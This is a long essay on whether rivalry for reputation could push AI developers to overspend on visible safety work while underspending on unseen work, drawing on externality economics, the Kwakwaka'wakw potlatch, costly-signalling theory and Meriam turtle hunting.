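# Competitive Giving and AI Safety: Would Rivalry for Status Make Developers Overspend on Visible Safety?

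## What would it mean to spend too much on visible safety?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, from everyday errors such as bad legal advice to catastrophes that could kill very large numbers of people. Much of the work happens inside developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Safety work uses money and computing power that developers could otherwise put into better products, and they often announce how much they spend. Competitive giving is a much older practice in which people raise their standing by publicly giving more than their rivals. If developers compete for a good reputation in a similar way, they might give too much to safety, or give the wrong things.

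The best-known case of competitive giving is the potlatch, a ceremonial feast of the peoples of the Pacific Northwest Coast at which a host gives away, and sometimes destroys, property before witnesses. When a chief hands out several hundred blankets, the guests can count them and take them home, and the chief would soon hear about it if the blankets were rotten. A safety fund is harder to judge. If a developer announces one of several hundred million dollars, the public can read the figure, but nobody can count how much the fund lowers the chance of some future harm. If the fund achieved nothing, the developer might not hear about it for years.

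The chief and the developer both stand to gain status, meaning standing in the eyes of others, which brings advantages. A chief might gain deference, and a developer might gain customers, recruits or lenient regulators. Both also send a signal, which is anything observable that other people use to form beliefs about the sender. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies this idea to AI companies and counts many things as signals, including press releases, agreements to independent audits, and whatever a company visibly leaves undone. Rosenstock suggests that in some circumstances it makes sense to aim for visible beneficence instead of beneficence as such. That is reasonable because outsiders can respond only to what they see, but for the same reason a developer can benefit by improving only what is visible.

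### Why a developer would normally spend too little

Economists ordinarily expect companies to underspend on safety because of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the activity that caused it. A factory that pollutes a river doesn't pay for the fish it kills downstream, so it pollutes more than it would if it owned the fish. Similarly, a developer pays the whole cost of making a model safer, but much of the harm this prevents would have fallen on others, such as a hospital that criminals attack with the model's help. A developer that considers only its own finances stops spending once the next dollar would save it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would save other people ten.

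Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, the document a company publishes before first selling shares to the public, clearly shows this split. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, observes that harms such as job losses and catastrophe appear in it as possible costs to Anthropic, while the costs to everyone else are not counted. This does not prove neglect, because a prospectus exists to warn investors, but it does show which harms a company counts as its own costs. Courts can make the company bear more of the harm by ordering it to pay damages, but it cannot pay more than it and its insurers have. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company itself warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry.

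Safety work is also partly a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can exclude others from it. A lower risk of global catastrophe is a public good, and so is a good method for detecting deception in models once it is published. Rivals benefit whether or not they helped pay for the work, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to fund it.

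A milder version of the problem arises even between companies that sign contracts with one another. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one language model provider and several competing firms that build products on its model. The provider's safety training benefits all of these firms, but the provider recovers only part of that value through the access fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

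Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models catastrophic risk differently. Three developers race towards AI that surpasses human scientists, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake. Each developer counts only its own loss, a third of the industry's, when it decides how fast to go. In Gan's main scenario, the racing developers cover the last stretch in 18 months, whereas they would take 69 under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, though these figures are illustrative and not forecasts. Gan attributes more of the extra risk in that scenario to the commercial prize for arriving early than to developers ignoring each other's losses. The model holds safety effort fixed and lets developers choose only their speed, so the result applies to delay as a safety measure and only indirectly to safety budgets. Still, Anthropic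 has acknowledged the pressure the model describes. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company warned investors that model capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and test matching safety measures.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. In Tsoy's model, for example, the competing firms that build products on the language model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's combined profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and does better against its rivals. The presumption of underspending is therefore strong for harms to strangers but weaker for errors that a paying customer would notice.

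Status gives a developer another private reason to spend on safety. If the public, recruits and regulators admire safety spending, some of the benefit that would have gone to strangers comes back to the developer as a good reputation. In principle, admiration could close the whole gap. But people can only admire spending they know about, so a developer that spends for admiration will spend on safety work that is visible.

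### What counts as safety spending

A developer spends on safety when it pays people to test its models or find ways to control them, gives those people computing power, or makes grants to outside researchers. Delay also counts as spending, because a developer that holds back a finished model for two more months of testing gives up two months of revenue and may lose customers to a rival.

Of these forms, the one that is easiest to put in a headline may not do the most good. In Gan's scenario, a developer divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Gan assumes, without a measurement, that safety gets 5 percent. If every racing developer had to raise that share to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. If all of them instead slowed to the pace of the common rule, it would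 fall to 4.1 percent. These results depend heavily on assumptions, in particular that extra safety computing brings quickly diminishing returns (four times as much makes safety learning only one and a half times as fast). But in that scenario, ranking developers by the share of computing power they give to safety would miss the larger effect of slowing down.

The border between safety work and product work is also unclear. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the field an agenda of five problems, including robustness to distributional shift. A system is robust in this sense if it keeps working properly in conditions unlike those of its training. A bank that buys a model wants this reliability and will pay for it.

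Security raises the same difficulty. The company policies collected in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include security as a safeguard. OpenAI requires security controls for models that could amplify severe harm, and Anthropic attaches a security standard to its higher risk levels. Securing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy, keeps them from terrorists, but it also keeps the company's most valuable property from its competitors. A single experiment can also serve both purposes, because legitimate safety research can make models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that outsiders could in principle measure a developer's computing power and distinguish training a model from serving customers, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder.

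One sensible rule is to count only safety spending that a developer would not have made anyway for the sake of its products. This rule is hard to apply because outsiders cannot observe what the developer would otherwise have done. A safety budget of $100 million might fund almost entirely new work, or it might be last year's security budget relabeled. Presenting work as a contribution to safety when it adds little or none is known as safetywashing, and it is easier when outsiders cannot clearly separate safety spending from ordinary product spending.

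The useful category for studying display is visible safety spending, which is the money, computing power or forgone revenue that a developer announces as serving safety, whether or not anyone can check it. Verifiability is a much stricter condition, because it requires that an independent party can confirm both the amount and the use.

### Three meanings of "too much"

A shareholder who says that a developer spends too much on safety usually means that the firm does not recover the money through sales, recruits, avoided lawsuits or goodwill. Such spending may still be less than society would want, because safety also benefits people outside the firm. Nor does it necessarily break any duty to shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests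 against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Conversely, a well-publicised fund that prevents no harm is not too much by the shareholder's test if it attracts enough good engineers to cover its cost.

Over-investment in total is a different problem, judged from society's point of view. A developer over-invests in total when it spends past the point where another dollar prevents a dollar's worth of harm. For this test, we have to assume the money goes to its best use. Otherwise a developer could waste its entire budget and never count as overspending, because some valuable work would always be left undone.

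Where that point lies depends on the size of the danger and on how well money reduces it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works this out for society as a whole and finds that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even with no value placed on future generations. An early version of Jones's paper shows the reasoning in a rough calculation. The ratio of spending on risk reduction to consumption should equal the product of three numbers:

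- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, which Jones puts at 0.01 or more;
- the risk itself, for which Jones takes a 1 percent chance of extinction over two decades;
- the value of a person's remaining life, which US agencies put at about $10 million, or 180 times annual consumption per person.

Their product is 1.8 percent. Jones concludes that society is very likely underinvesting. That conclusion depends on the inputs, and Jones allows for scenarios in which the right amount is zero because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. With the baseline values in Jones's approximate formula, the break-even point is an extinction risk of about a third of one percent. A reader who thinks the risk is lower than that could consistently hold that any spending against extinction is too much, although the case for preventing ordinary accidents and misuse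 would remain. Jones's calculation is also for society as a whole and does not determine how much any one developer should pay.

Over-investment in the mix means spending too much on visible safety work and too little on less visible work, regardless of the total. Competition for status makes this complaint the most plausible one, and the overall budget cannot reveal whether it is true. Outsiders comparing developers tend to rely on public information. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the safety share of companies' research from their publications, but acknowledges that the figure might have little connection to the effort that matters. If recruits and journalists rely on such figures anyway, a developer has a reason to publish more safety research, but no similar reason to fix a flaw unknown to outsiders.

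### A numerical case

A developer can spend too little on safety overall while spending too much on visible safety work. Suppose a developer buys two kinds of safety work in blocks of $10 million: unseen work, such as internal testing, and visible work, such as a public fund. Each further block of either kind prevents less harm than the one before. The developer would have borne a tenth of any harm prevented, so it receives a tenth of the benefit. Visible work also improves its reputation, which is worth $20 million for the first block and $15 million, $12 million, $10 million, $6 million and $3 million for the next five. All these figures are invented.

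| $10 million block | Unseen work: harm prevented ($m) | Unseen work: developer's gain ($m) | Visible work: harm prevented ($m) | Visible work: developer's gain ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 | 12 | 30 | 23 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 20 | 17 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 6 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 25 | 2.5 | 3 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.5 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 3 |

Society would want every block that prevents more than $10 million of harm, which means five blocks of unseen work and two of visible work, or $70 million in all. The developer buys every block that brings it more than $10 million, which means one block of unseen work and four of visible work, or $50 million. It spends $20 million too little in total, but it spends $40 million on visible work, twice what society would choose. The last two visible blocks cost $20 million and prevent $9 million of harm. Shareholders have no reason to object,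 because every block brings the developer more than it costs.

In this example, the developer loses more by choosing the wrong mix of safety work than by spending too little overall. Its $50 million now prevents $179 million of harm. Moving the last two visible blocks into unseen work would raise that to $270 million, and then adding the missing $20 million would raise it to $310 million. This ranking depends on the invented numbers, and the difference would be smaller if the figures for unseen work varied less from block to block. The first two visible blocks are also well worth having, so ending all visible work would be a mistake. The remedy might be to make more of the unseen work visible, for instance by letting an independent auditor confirm it.

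If people admired visible safety work more, the developer's total spending would rise without correcting the split between visible and unseen work. If a good reputation were valuable enough to make seven visible blocks worth buying, the developer would spend $80 million, more than the $70 million that society would choose. It would still buy only one block of unseen work, even though the next dollar of internal testing would prevent six dollars of harm.

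## Did rank in the potlatch rise with the amount given away or destroyed?

The numerical case assumed that a developer's reputation improves with each block of visible spending. Many people think the potlatch openly follows the same rule, and the people who hold potlatches today describe it in similar terms. A host who gives more gifts achieves higher status, according to *Potlatch Means “To Give”*, published by U'mista, a Kwakwaka'wakw cultural centre. Anthropologists have argued for a century over how literally to take this.

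Writers often confuse rank with status. Rank was a formal place in an order of hereditary titles. Status also included the admiration and deference people gave the title's holder. A chief could therefore gain a great deal of status from a large gift without rising in rank.

### Hosts and witnesses

The most influential descriptions of the potlatch concern the Kwakwaka'wakw, the speakers of Kwak'wala, who live on northern Vancouver Island and the nearby islands and mainland of British Columbia. Older works call all of them Kwakiutl, although that name properly belongs to the tribes around Fort Rupert, a trading post on the island. Other peoples along the coast also held potlatches. The word "potlatch" means "to give" in Chinook Jargon, a trade language.

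The hosts were nobles. *Der Nordwestküsten-Potlatch aus wissenskultureller Perspektive* (Kammler 2009) divides the coast's people into nobles, commoners and slaves. Commoners belonged to the community but had no hereditary titles to pass on. Each Kwakwaka'wakw kin group owned a set of named titles. A title gave its holder a seat at gatherings and often the right to a crest, a dance or a fishing ground. *The Potlatch as Fractional Reserve Banking* (Johnsen 2016) gives the traditional count as 658 ranked positions. A family might hold a potlatch to name a child, celebrate a marriage, pass a title to an heir or mourn the dead. Some hosts gave one to restore their reputation after a humiliation.

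The guests came as witnesses. They watched the host display the masks and dances that the family claimed to own, heard who would hold the title, and received gifts. Guests of higher rank received more valuable gifts. In the legal terms Johnsen uses, guests who accepted the gifts without objecting could not dispute the host's claims later. Nobody kept a written register of titles, so the claims depended on what several hundred guests remembered.

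The guests' acceptance on the day did not fully establish the title. Homer Barnett, an anthropologist who wrote an influential analysis of the potlatch in 1938, and others after him stressed recognition at later potlatches. When one of the guests later gave a potlatch, that guest would call up the new title-holder by name to receive a gift, and only then was it clear that the earlier potlatch had worked. If the guests ignored the title afterwards, the chief's gifts had failed to secure it, however large they were.

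### The sale of a copper

Rivalry over amounts is easiest to see in the sale of coppers, shield-shaped copper plates that each had a name. The metal was worth little. A copper's value depended on how much property the last buyer had paid for it, and each new buyer tried to pay more. Franz Boas, the anthropologist whose 1897 account shaped most later writing on the potlatch, compared coppers to high-denomination banknotes in a passage Johnsen quotes. Owners offered their coppers to rival tribes. If no one in the rival tribe would buy, the tribe was admitting that it lacked the means, and it lost prestige.

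Boas describes in detail one sale from the winter of 1894–95. The Mamaleleqala, a Kwakwaka'wakw tribe, offered the Kwakiutl of Fort Rupert a copper whose name meant that all other coppers were ashamed to look at it. Walas Nemogwis, the owner's father, handled the sale. Owaxalagilis, a Kwakiutl chief, agreed to buy the copper and asked his own tribe to repay what they owed him so that he could buy it quickly. Young men piled the blankets on the beach while a Kwakiutl officer counted them aloud in pairs. Three men from outside the buyer's tribe kept the tally with stones.

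Owaxalagilis opened with 1,000 blankets and announced that he would give no more unless the chiefs asked for more. They did.

| Step in the sale | Value added, in blankets | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owaxalagilis makes his opening offer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Olsiwit, speaking for the sellers, asks for more | 200 | 1,200 |
| Gegeslen asks for a price that matches his own greatness | 400 | 1,600 |
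| Yaqalenlis, who says he once paid 4,000 for this copper, asks for more | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| Walas Nemogwis lies down and covers his face, and the buyer sends for more | 600 | 3,200 |
| The sellers ask for boxes to hold the blankets, and the buyer pays in five canoes | 500 | 3,700 |
| The buyer "adorns" the sellers' chiefs with 200 blankets and two canoes | 300 | 4,000 |
| The buyer adds more after the seller has accepted | 200 | 4,200 |

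An ordinary buyer would have stopped at 4,000 blankets, because Walas Nemogwis had just accepted that price. Owaxalagilis instead complained that Walas Nemogwis had accepted too soon and must think poorly of him, then had his sister bring out another 200. He probably wanted to exceed the 4,000 that Yaqalenlis claimed to have paid. Earlier, with only 1,600 blankets on the beach, Owaxalagilis had boasted that "this mountain of blankets rises through our heaven". Boas gives the price of a blanket as 50 cents, so the final payment of 4,200 blankets was worth about $2,100.

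Custom required the seller to distribute the blankets among his own tribe the next day, first paying his old debts and then giving presents with whatever remained. The buyer had not saved up the whole payment alone, because custom also required the members of his tribe to help him with loans. The public sale therefore tested his credit and his following as much as his personal fortune.

A copper's reputed value might not be what anyone had paid for it, even with three men keeping count. Boas also lists coppers held at Fort Rupert at about this time and values one of the same name at 7,500 blankets. Either two coppers shared the name or the larger figure was partly a boast.

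### Loans and gifts

Boas thought the potlatch rested on the investment of property at interest. He recorded the rates, which Johnsen also quotes. Someone who borrowed five blankets returned six after a few months, seven after six months, or ten after a year or more. A man with poor credit could pawn his name for 30 blankets, but he could not use the name until he returned 100.

In Boas's account, a boy started his career by borrowing about 100 blankets and distributing them among his tribe. When the other members held their own distributions, they gave him back three times what he had given them. He then had 300 blankets and owed his lenders 200. If potlatch gifts generally worked like this, a chief who gave away 1,000 blankets could expect to get back far more than he gave, and guests could learn little from the amount about what he had sacrificed.

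Not all gifts can have worked like this, because every blanket one person receives is one that someone else has given. Givers as a group could treble what they gave only if new blankets kept arriving fast enough. Older relatives may well have accepted a loss to start a boy off, but that would be a subsidy and not a general rate of return.

Kammler concludes that Boas confused the gifts given at a potlatch with the blanket loans, made at interest, that financed it. Edward Curtis, who photographed and studied the Kwakwaka'wakw, wrote in 1915 that a man who demanded interest on a potlatch gift would make himself ridiculous. Decades later, Philip Drucker and Robert Heizer asked hosts whether they expected a return. The hosts answered that only a fraction of the guests were likely to hold a potlatch in the foreseeable future, and that nobody kept exact accounts.

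Gifts still created obligations. Kammler, following the anthropologist Wayne Suttles, describes a general principle of reciprocity between kin groups, in which the return had to be fitting but did not have to match a particular sum. Johnsen puts more weight on repayment and treats potlatch gifts as a form of lending, but concedes that the evidence for the larger theory that the potlatch worked as a banking system is preliminary and thin. Curtis and the hosts themselves seem more reliable on this point, so a chief probably did part with most of what he gave away, though he might be in debt for years as a result.

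### Destroying property

A chief could also burn blankets or a canoe, or break a copper. According to Boas, this showed that the chief cared less about property than his rival did. If the rival could not soon destroy an equal amount, his name was "broken" and he lost his influence in the tribe, while the destroyer gained renown. U'mista similarly describes breaking a copper as once the most formidable challenge an owner could make. The rival had to break a copper of equal or greater value or be humiliated before the community.

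Feasts could work in a similar way. At a grease feast, the host burned large quantities of oil from the oulachon, a small, very fatty fish, until the heat nearly scorched the guests. They had to sit still, because moving counted as a defeat. A guest who believed he had given a greater feast could refuse the spoon of oil he was offered, fetch a copper and break it to "squelch" the fire. The host then had to answer with coppers of his own.

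Whoever lost more property won these contests, but much of the loss was recoverable. Boas reports that in most cases the broken copper survived. The owner cut off one piece after another, perhaps in quarrels with different rivals, until only a T-shaped ridge remained, which was worth two-thirds of the whole. Someone might then buy all the pieces and rivet them together. The repaired copper was worth more than the original because its rivets proved that an earlier owner had been willing to destroy property.

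In at least one case, spectators gave more credit for a real loss than for an apparent one. A chief who gave the fragments of his copper to a rival might expect to get them back, together with the pieces of the rival's copper. If the rival instead threw both coppers into the sea, people judged the rival the superior man, because nobody could recover them.

A chief who sank a copper also lost much more than the community did. The chief gave up the chance to sell it for thousands of blankets, but the blankets still existed and could keep people warm. The community lost only a plate of cheap metal. When a chief burned canoes or food, the community lost useful things too.

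Not all destruction was aimed at a rival. Chiefs also destroyed or gave away property when they built a house, raised a pole or saw a son initiated into a secret society, and they often did so in the name of their heir.

### Acquiring rank or confirming it

Marcel Mauss, the French sociologist who made the potlatch famous in his essay *The Gift*, saw it as a struggle in which nobles settled their places in the hierarchy by giving more than their rivals could repay. Ruth Benedict, an American anthropologist, went further and found a "megalomaniac paranoid trend" in Kwakiutl culture. Kammler points out that both relied on much the same early material from Boas. Their agreement therefore does little to confirm what Boas wrote.

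Kammler argues that nobles used the potlatch to validate rank, whereas Boas described it as a way of acquiring rank. Titles normally went to the eldest child, so everyone knew the heir long before the ceremony, and the order of the kin groups within a community was usually settled too. The Burke Museum also calls the potlatch a public validation of rank.

If this is right, the amount mattered mainly as a threshold. ROTEL's *Ranked Societies and Chiefdoms*, a textbook chapter, describes how guests praised a new chief in their speeches if his gifts were appropriate and were noticeably cooler if he fell short. A chief risked losing recognition by giving too little. If he gave twice what the guests expected, he would have become famous for it but would not normally have passed the chief ranked just above him.

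Johnsen disagrees, arguing that rankings changed with recent success. Johnsen quotes a Fort Rupert speaker who warns that his tribe is only one potlatch ahead of the Koskimo, a rival tribe, though their fathers had been four ahead. The speech is good evidence that tribes kept score against each other, but it does not show that anyone rose or fell within the 658 positions, and the score counted potlatches, not blankets.

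Johnsen has a stronger case where two chiefs claimed the same place. One chief would give a potlatch and state his claim, and the other would try to outdo him. This went on until one had given away or destroyed more than the other could match. Here the amount did decide the outcome, and the prize could be a valuable fishing site.

Johnsen also suggests why such a system might have suited everyone. Salmon runs vary from stream to stream and from year to year. A tribe whose run had failed had little to lose by raiding a neighbour, while the neighbour, busy with a good catch, had a lot to lose by fighting. The prosperous tribe could do better by paying the other not to raid, and could expect similar help when its own run failed. On this theory, potlatch gifts protected property rights with less loss than war, and a tribe that did not give would have dropped in the ranking. The theory could explain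 gifts between tribes, but not why a chief would sink a copper in the sea.

Competition was also much weaker on some parts of the coast. Suttles found little rivalry in the potlatches of the Coast Salish, who lived further south. Kammler suggests this may be because some of their commoners lived in separate settlements and could not use potlatches to rise. Among the Haida and Tlingit in the north, members of a clan might compete to succeed a chief, but they had settled the succession by the time of the great potlatch, so a host there, as among the Coast Salish, had little to gain by giving more.

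### Why the amounts grew

The anthropologist Helen Codere dated what she called the potlatch period of the Kwakwaka'wakw from 1849 to 1921, according to ABC BookWorld. In 1849 the Hudson's Bay Company, a British fur-trading company, founded Fort Rupert, and several tribes that had lived far apart moved close to the post. *Qagyuhl village at Fort Rupert* (2018) records that one of them abandoned its village on Turnour Island to do so. As neighbours, the tribes invited one another to feasts and potlatches more often.

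The post also sold woollen blankets. Hosts had previously given away animal skins, which differed in species, size and quality, so two distributions were hard to compare. Trade blankets were all alike. As Kammler notes, people could now measure a potlatch's size by counting such factory goods, and anyone could tell that 2,000 blankets were more than 1,500.

The amounts given away became very large. A newspaper clipping reproduced in *1889, BC* (2023) announces a potlatch that a man known as Captain Jim planned to hold at Fort Rupert around Christmas. He would give away 6,600 blankets, 300 pairs of silver bracelets and 40 large canoes. With food, the newspaper valued it all at $10,000. By comparison, in one family history from the late eighteenth century, a bride's father gives his son-in-law just over 300 skins in three payments, along with titles, slaves and a copper. The comparison is rough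 because this was a marriage payment, not a potlatch, and a good skin was worth more than a cheap blanket. Some of the growth must also reflect higher incomes from trade rather than a willingness to give away a larger share of one's wealth.

Meanwhile the population was collapsing. Between about 1770 and 1880, smallpox, measles and other introduced diseases may have killed 80 to 90 percent of the people of the Northwest Coast, according to estimates that Johnsen cites. Soon there were more vacant titles than nobles to fill them, and commoners, some of whom had earned money, constructed genealogies to support their claims. Kammler explains that victory in competitive giving became the test of such a claimant's fitness for a title. ROTEL reports that Drucker also traced the competitive potlatch to sudden demographic change.

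Warfare was ending in the same decades, because the British now sent gunboats to punish it. Chiefs began to use potlatches to pursue quarrels that they might once have fought with weapons. Codere centred her history on this change, and concluded that a "limitless pursuit of a kind of social prestige" held Kwakiutl history together while the means of pursuing it shifted from war to potlatching. The blog post *Fighting with Property* (2020) reproduces this conclusion from her book of the same name.

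"Limitless" is hard to reconcile with a system that mostly confirmed heirs in titles already due to them. It better fits the late nineteenth century, when titles were open and goods were cheap. Masco (1995), in *It Is a Strict Law That Bids Us Dance*, complains that different theories of the potlatch all tend to underestimate the impact of European colonisation. Boas did his fieldwork during this upheaval, and later theorists treated what he observed as the potlatch's normal form.

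This explanation has weaknesses. Records from before 1849 are much thinner, so part of the apparent rise in rivalry may reflect more people writing about it. Epidemics and trade blankets also reached the whole coast, including the Coast Salish, whose potlatches remained fairly uncompetitive. Disease and trade were therefore probably not enough on their own. People also had to believe that a potlatch could win them a better position.

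### The ban and the living practice

Canada banned the potlatch from 1885 to 1951. Missionaries and officials thought it wasteful and said it impoverished those who took part. The law was weak at first. After the first prosecution, in 1889, the chief justice of British Columbia released the defendant and called the definition of the offence too vague. That year a newspaper openly announced Captain Jim's potlatch. Enforcement became much harsher under Duncan Campbell Scott, who took charge of the Department of Indian Affairs in 1913 and obtained summary procedures against potlatching in 1918.

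In 1921 Daniel Cranmer, a Kwakwaka'wakw chief, nevertheless gave a potlatch that was reportedly the largest up to that time, according to Daily Kos' *Indians 101 Outlawing the potlatch in Canada*. The authorities seized a large collection of potlatch property in 1922. According to U'mista, they appraised it at $1,456, excluding the coppers, for which they paid nothing. U'mista also mentions a copper worth 9,000 blankets, which would be $4,500 at Boas's price per blanket, about three times the appraisal of everything else. A copper had this value only among people who knew its history and would compete to own it.

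Some hosts moved their potlatches to remote inlets that officials could hardly reach. Others separated the dancing from the gifts, which they handed out in private. Johnsen notes that the participants found this difficult because they relied on public witnesses to remember who owed what.

The Kwakwaka'wakw still hold potlatches, most often to honour an elder or other important person who has died. A family may spend years gathering the gifts, which now include towels, laundry baskets, T-shirts, coffee and oulachon oil. U'mista still describes the wealthiest people as those who accumulate the most and then give it all away. But the most treasured gift is a song, which no quantity of blankets can equal. The community also forbids breaking a copper in the ceremonial Bighouse, because it considers this a hostile act. The link between generosity and status has therefore survived without the most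 aggressive form of competition.

### When giving more raised a chief's standing

The evidence fits a conditional rule better than a simple one. A larger gift usually brought a host more renown, but the benefit depended on several conditions, and a higher position required more than generosity:

- The host had a credible claim to the title, through birth, marriage or, once many titles stood vacant, a genealogy that other people would accept.
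- Guests of rank saw the gifts, accepted them, and later used the title when they gave potlatches of their own.
- The guests could count the property and knew roughly what it was worth.
- The gifts at least matched what guests expected from someone with that title. Property beyond this normally added to the host's fame and not to his rank.
- For a larger amount to win a position, the position had to be open, as with a vacant title or a disputed fishing site, and the rival had to be unable to match it.
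- When a chief destroyed property to defeat a rival, he gained most if the spectators believed that he could not get it back.
- The host kept his credit with those who had lent him blankets, and did not spoil the effect by demanding interest on his gifts.

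## What can an expensive display prove about the one who makes it?

When Owaxalagilis piled up 4,200 blankets for a copper, the onlookers learned that he either owned that many or knew people who would lend them to him, but not whether he was kind or careful. An expensive act is evidence of whatever makes it easier to perform, which may not be what the audience wants to know. Economists and biologists have worked out fairly exactly when the cost of an act is evidence about the one who performs it.

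### How cost can keep a signal honest

In 1899 the American economist Thorstein Veblen asked why rich people spent so much on clothes, jewellery and pastimes of no practical use. He answered that wealth wins esteem only when other people see evidence of it, and that only the rich can afford to waste money. He called such spending conspicuous consumption. In their critical history *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) object that Veblen never explained why the rich do not show off with useful things that the poor also cannot afford. A chief who gave away woollen blankets was showing off in roughly this way.

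In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how such a signal could work in a job market. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but can see how much schooling the applicant has had. Spence assumed that schooling doesn't make workers more productive, and that able people need less time, money and effort to complete it. In his numerical example, employers pay 2 to workers they believe to be able and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of schooling costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker half that.

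Suppose employers pay the higher wage to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling. An able worker gets the schooling because it costs him 0.75 and raises his wage by 1. A less able worker doesn't, because it would cost him 1.5 for the same raise. Employers are therefore right to treat the schooling as a sign of ability, and nobody has a reason to change what they do. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, in which everyone who has a quality sends the signal and nobody else does.

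Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would have separated the workers equally well. At 1.9 units, able workers pay nearly twice as much as they would at just over 1, and employers learn nothing more. An honest signal can therefore be much more expensive than it needs to be because the audience has come to expect that much.

Amotz Zahavi, an Israeli biologist, proposed a similar idea for animals in 1975. A peacock's long tail makes it harder to survive, so he called it a handicap and argued that a male who survives with one has passed a test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 strong males and 40 of every 100 weak ones would live to breed without long tails, but only 60 and 5 would with them. A peahen would then get a strong male two times in three if she picked a short-tailed survivor, and twelve times in thirteen if she picked a long-tailed one. But her chicks may inherit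 the tail as well as the strength. The biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out that this could cancel her gain, and in early mathematical models, the idea did not work in this form.

Two years later Zahavi suggested that males adjust their displays to their condition, because the same display does more harm to a weak male. In 1990 the biologist Alan Grafen built a mathematical model of this idea, in which each male chooses how much to advertise and females cannot see his quality directly. If a little more advertising harms a weak male more than a strong one, the stable outcome is that better males advertise more and females judge them correctly. Grafen's paper persuaded most biologists that Zahavi had been right.

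For both Spence and Grafen, a signal separates two groups if the reward for sending it exceeds the cost for those who have the quality and is less than the cost for those who lack it. This is possible only if those who lack the quality face a higher cost or get a smaller reward. A high cost is not enough by itself. If an act costs every company a billion dollars and rewards every company equally, the audience learns nothing from it about how the companies differ.

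### Turtle hunting among the Meriam

Smith and Bliege Bird (2000), in *Turtle hunting and tombstone opening*, applied the theory to public generosity on Mer, an island of about 430 people in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea. A few years after a death, the family unveils a permanent tombstone and gives a feast that anyone on the island may attend, for which men supply turtles. From May to October the turtles stay on reefs 16 to 20 kilometres away, so a crew of three to six men chases them in a motorboat until one man can jump into the open water and secure the turtle. The crew gives it to the family alive and whole.

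Smith and Bliege Bird reasoned that if turtle hunting is a costly signal, success must reveal real ability. Jumpers need strength and a willingness to risk injury, while the leader needs to know the reefs and bear the expense. Over a year, only 15 of the 97 men aged 16 to 50 took part in the distant hunts. In the nesting season, when turtles crawl up the beaches, 65 men, 16 women and 16 children collected them. The contrast fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect because it shows who hunted, not what the others would have risked or spent by hunting. Some men may not have had a boat or been interested.

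The theory also requires that hunters bear a cost that nobody repays, and the evidence for this is much better. Hunters claimed no share of the 54 turtles in the sample that went to feasts, and they bought their own fuel, at about 60 Australian dollars per boat. Islanders were no more likely to name hunters than other men as valuable allies. Repayment would have been hard to organise in any case, because a hunter could not withhold meat from feast guests who had never done anything for him.

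An audience must also notice who did what. Gossip at the feast soon spread the hunters' names. A crew that brought a small male turtle, which has less of the prized fat, might face ridicule. When Smith and Bliege Bird asked 18 men to name good turtle hunters, three hunters received 38 percent of the nominations.

Finally, hunting must benefit hunters overall. Younger hunters said that elders paid them more respect, and older men said that a hunting reputation impressed the parents of hard-working brides. In preliminary figures, hunters also appeared to have more children than other men of their age. But this does not show that the signal caused the benefits, because healthy, confident men might both hunt more and have more children. The 13 women interviewed did not mention hunting ability when they described what they wanted in a partner. Smith and Bliege Bird acknowledged that they could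 not yet prove their explanation.

They also suggest that people compete by feeding their neighbours rather than fighting them because free food draws a crowd, which can compare several givers at once. But they add that a larger gift is a better signal only if it takes more of the quality in question. Larger prey is generally harder to find and kill, whereas a larger haul of sardines takes more time but not necessarily more skill. Similarly, a developer that doubles its safety fund needs twice as much money but does not have to be any more careful.

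### What potlatch gifts revealed

The anthropologist James Boone argued in 1998 that generosity can benefit the giver over a very long period. A generous display shows that someone can bear a short-term loss, and it reinforces a status that may help the person survive a rare disaster such as a famine. *Costly Signaling Theory*, an overview of the field, cites evidence that among the Ache of Paraguay, people who shared more than average in good times later received more help in bad times. This supports Boone's claim that generosity brings help, but the neighbours may have been returning a favour, in which case the gifts worked as insurance and did not need to signal anything.

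Smith and Bliege Bird mention the potlatch alongside the Meriam feasts as generosity before a broad audience. But recipients repaid some potlatch gifts, so the potlatch also only partly meets the requirement that the cost go unrepaid.

A gift that is partly repaid costs the giver less, but it can still be evidence of his standing if a chief of high standing paid less to give it than a pretender would have. The interest rates Boas recorded suggest that he did. Suppose two men each borrowed 30 blankets for a year and gave them away, and the guests eventually returned all of them. A man with ordinary credit would still have paid 30 blankets in interest, while a man who had to pawn his name would have paid 70.

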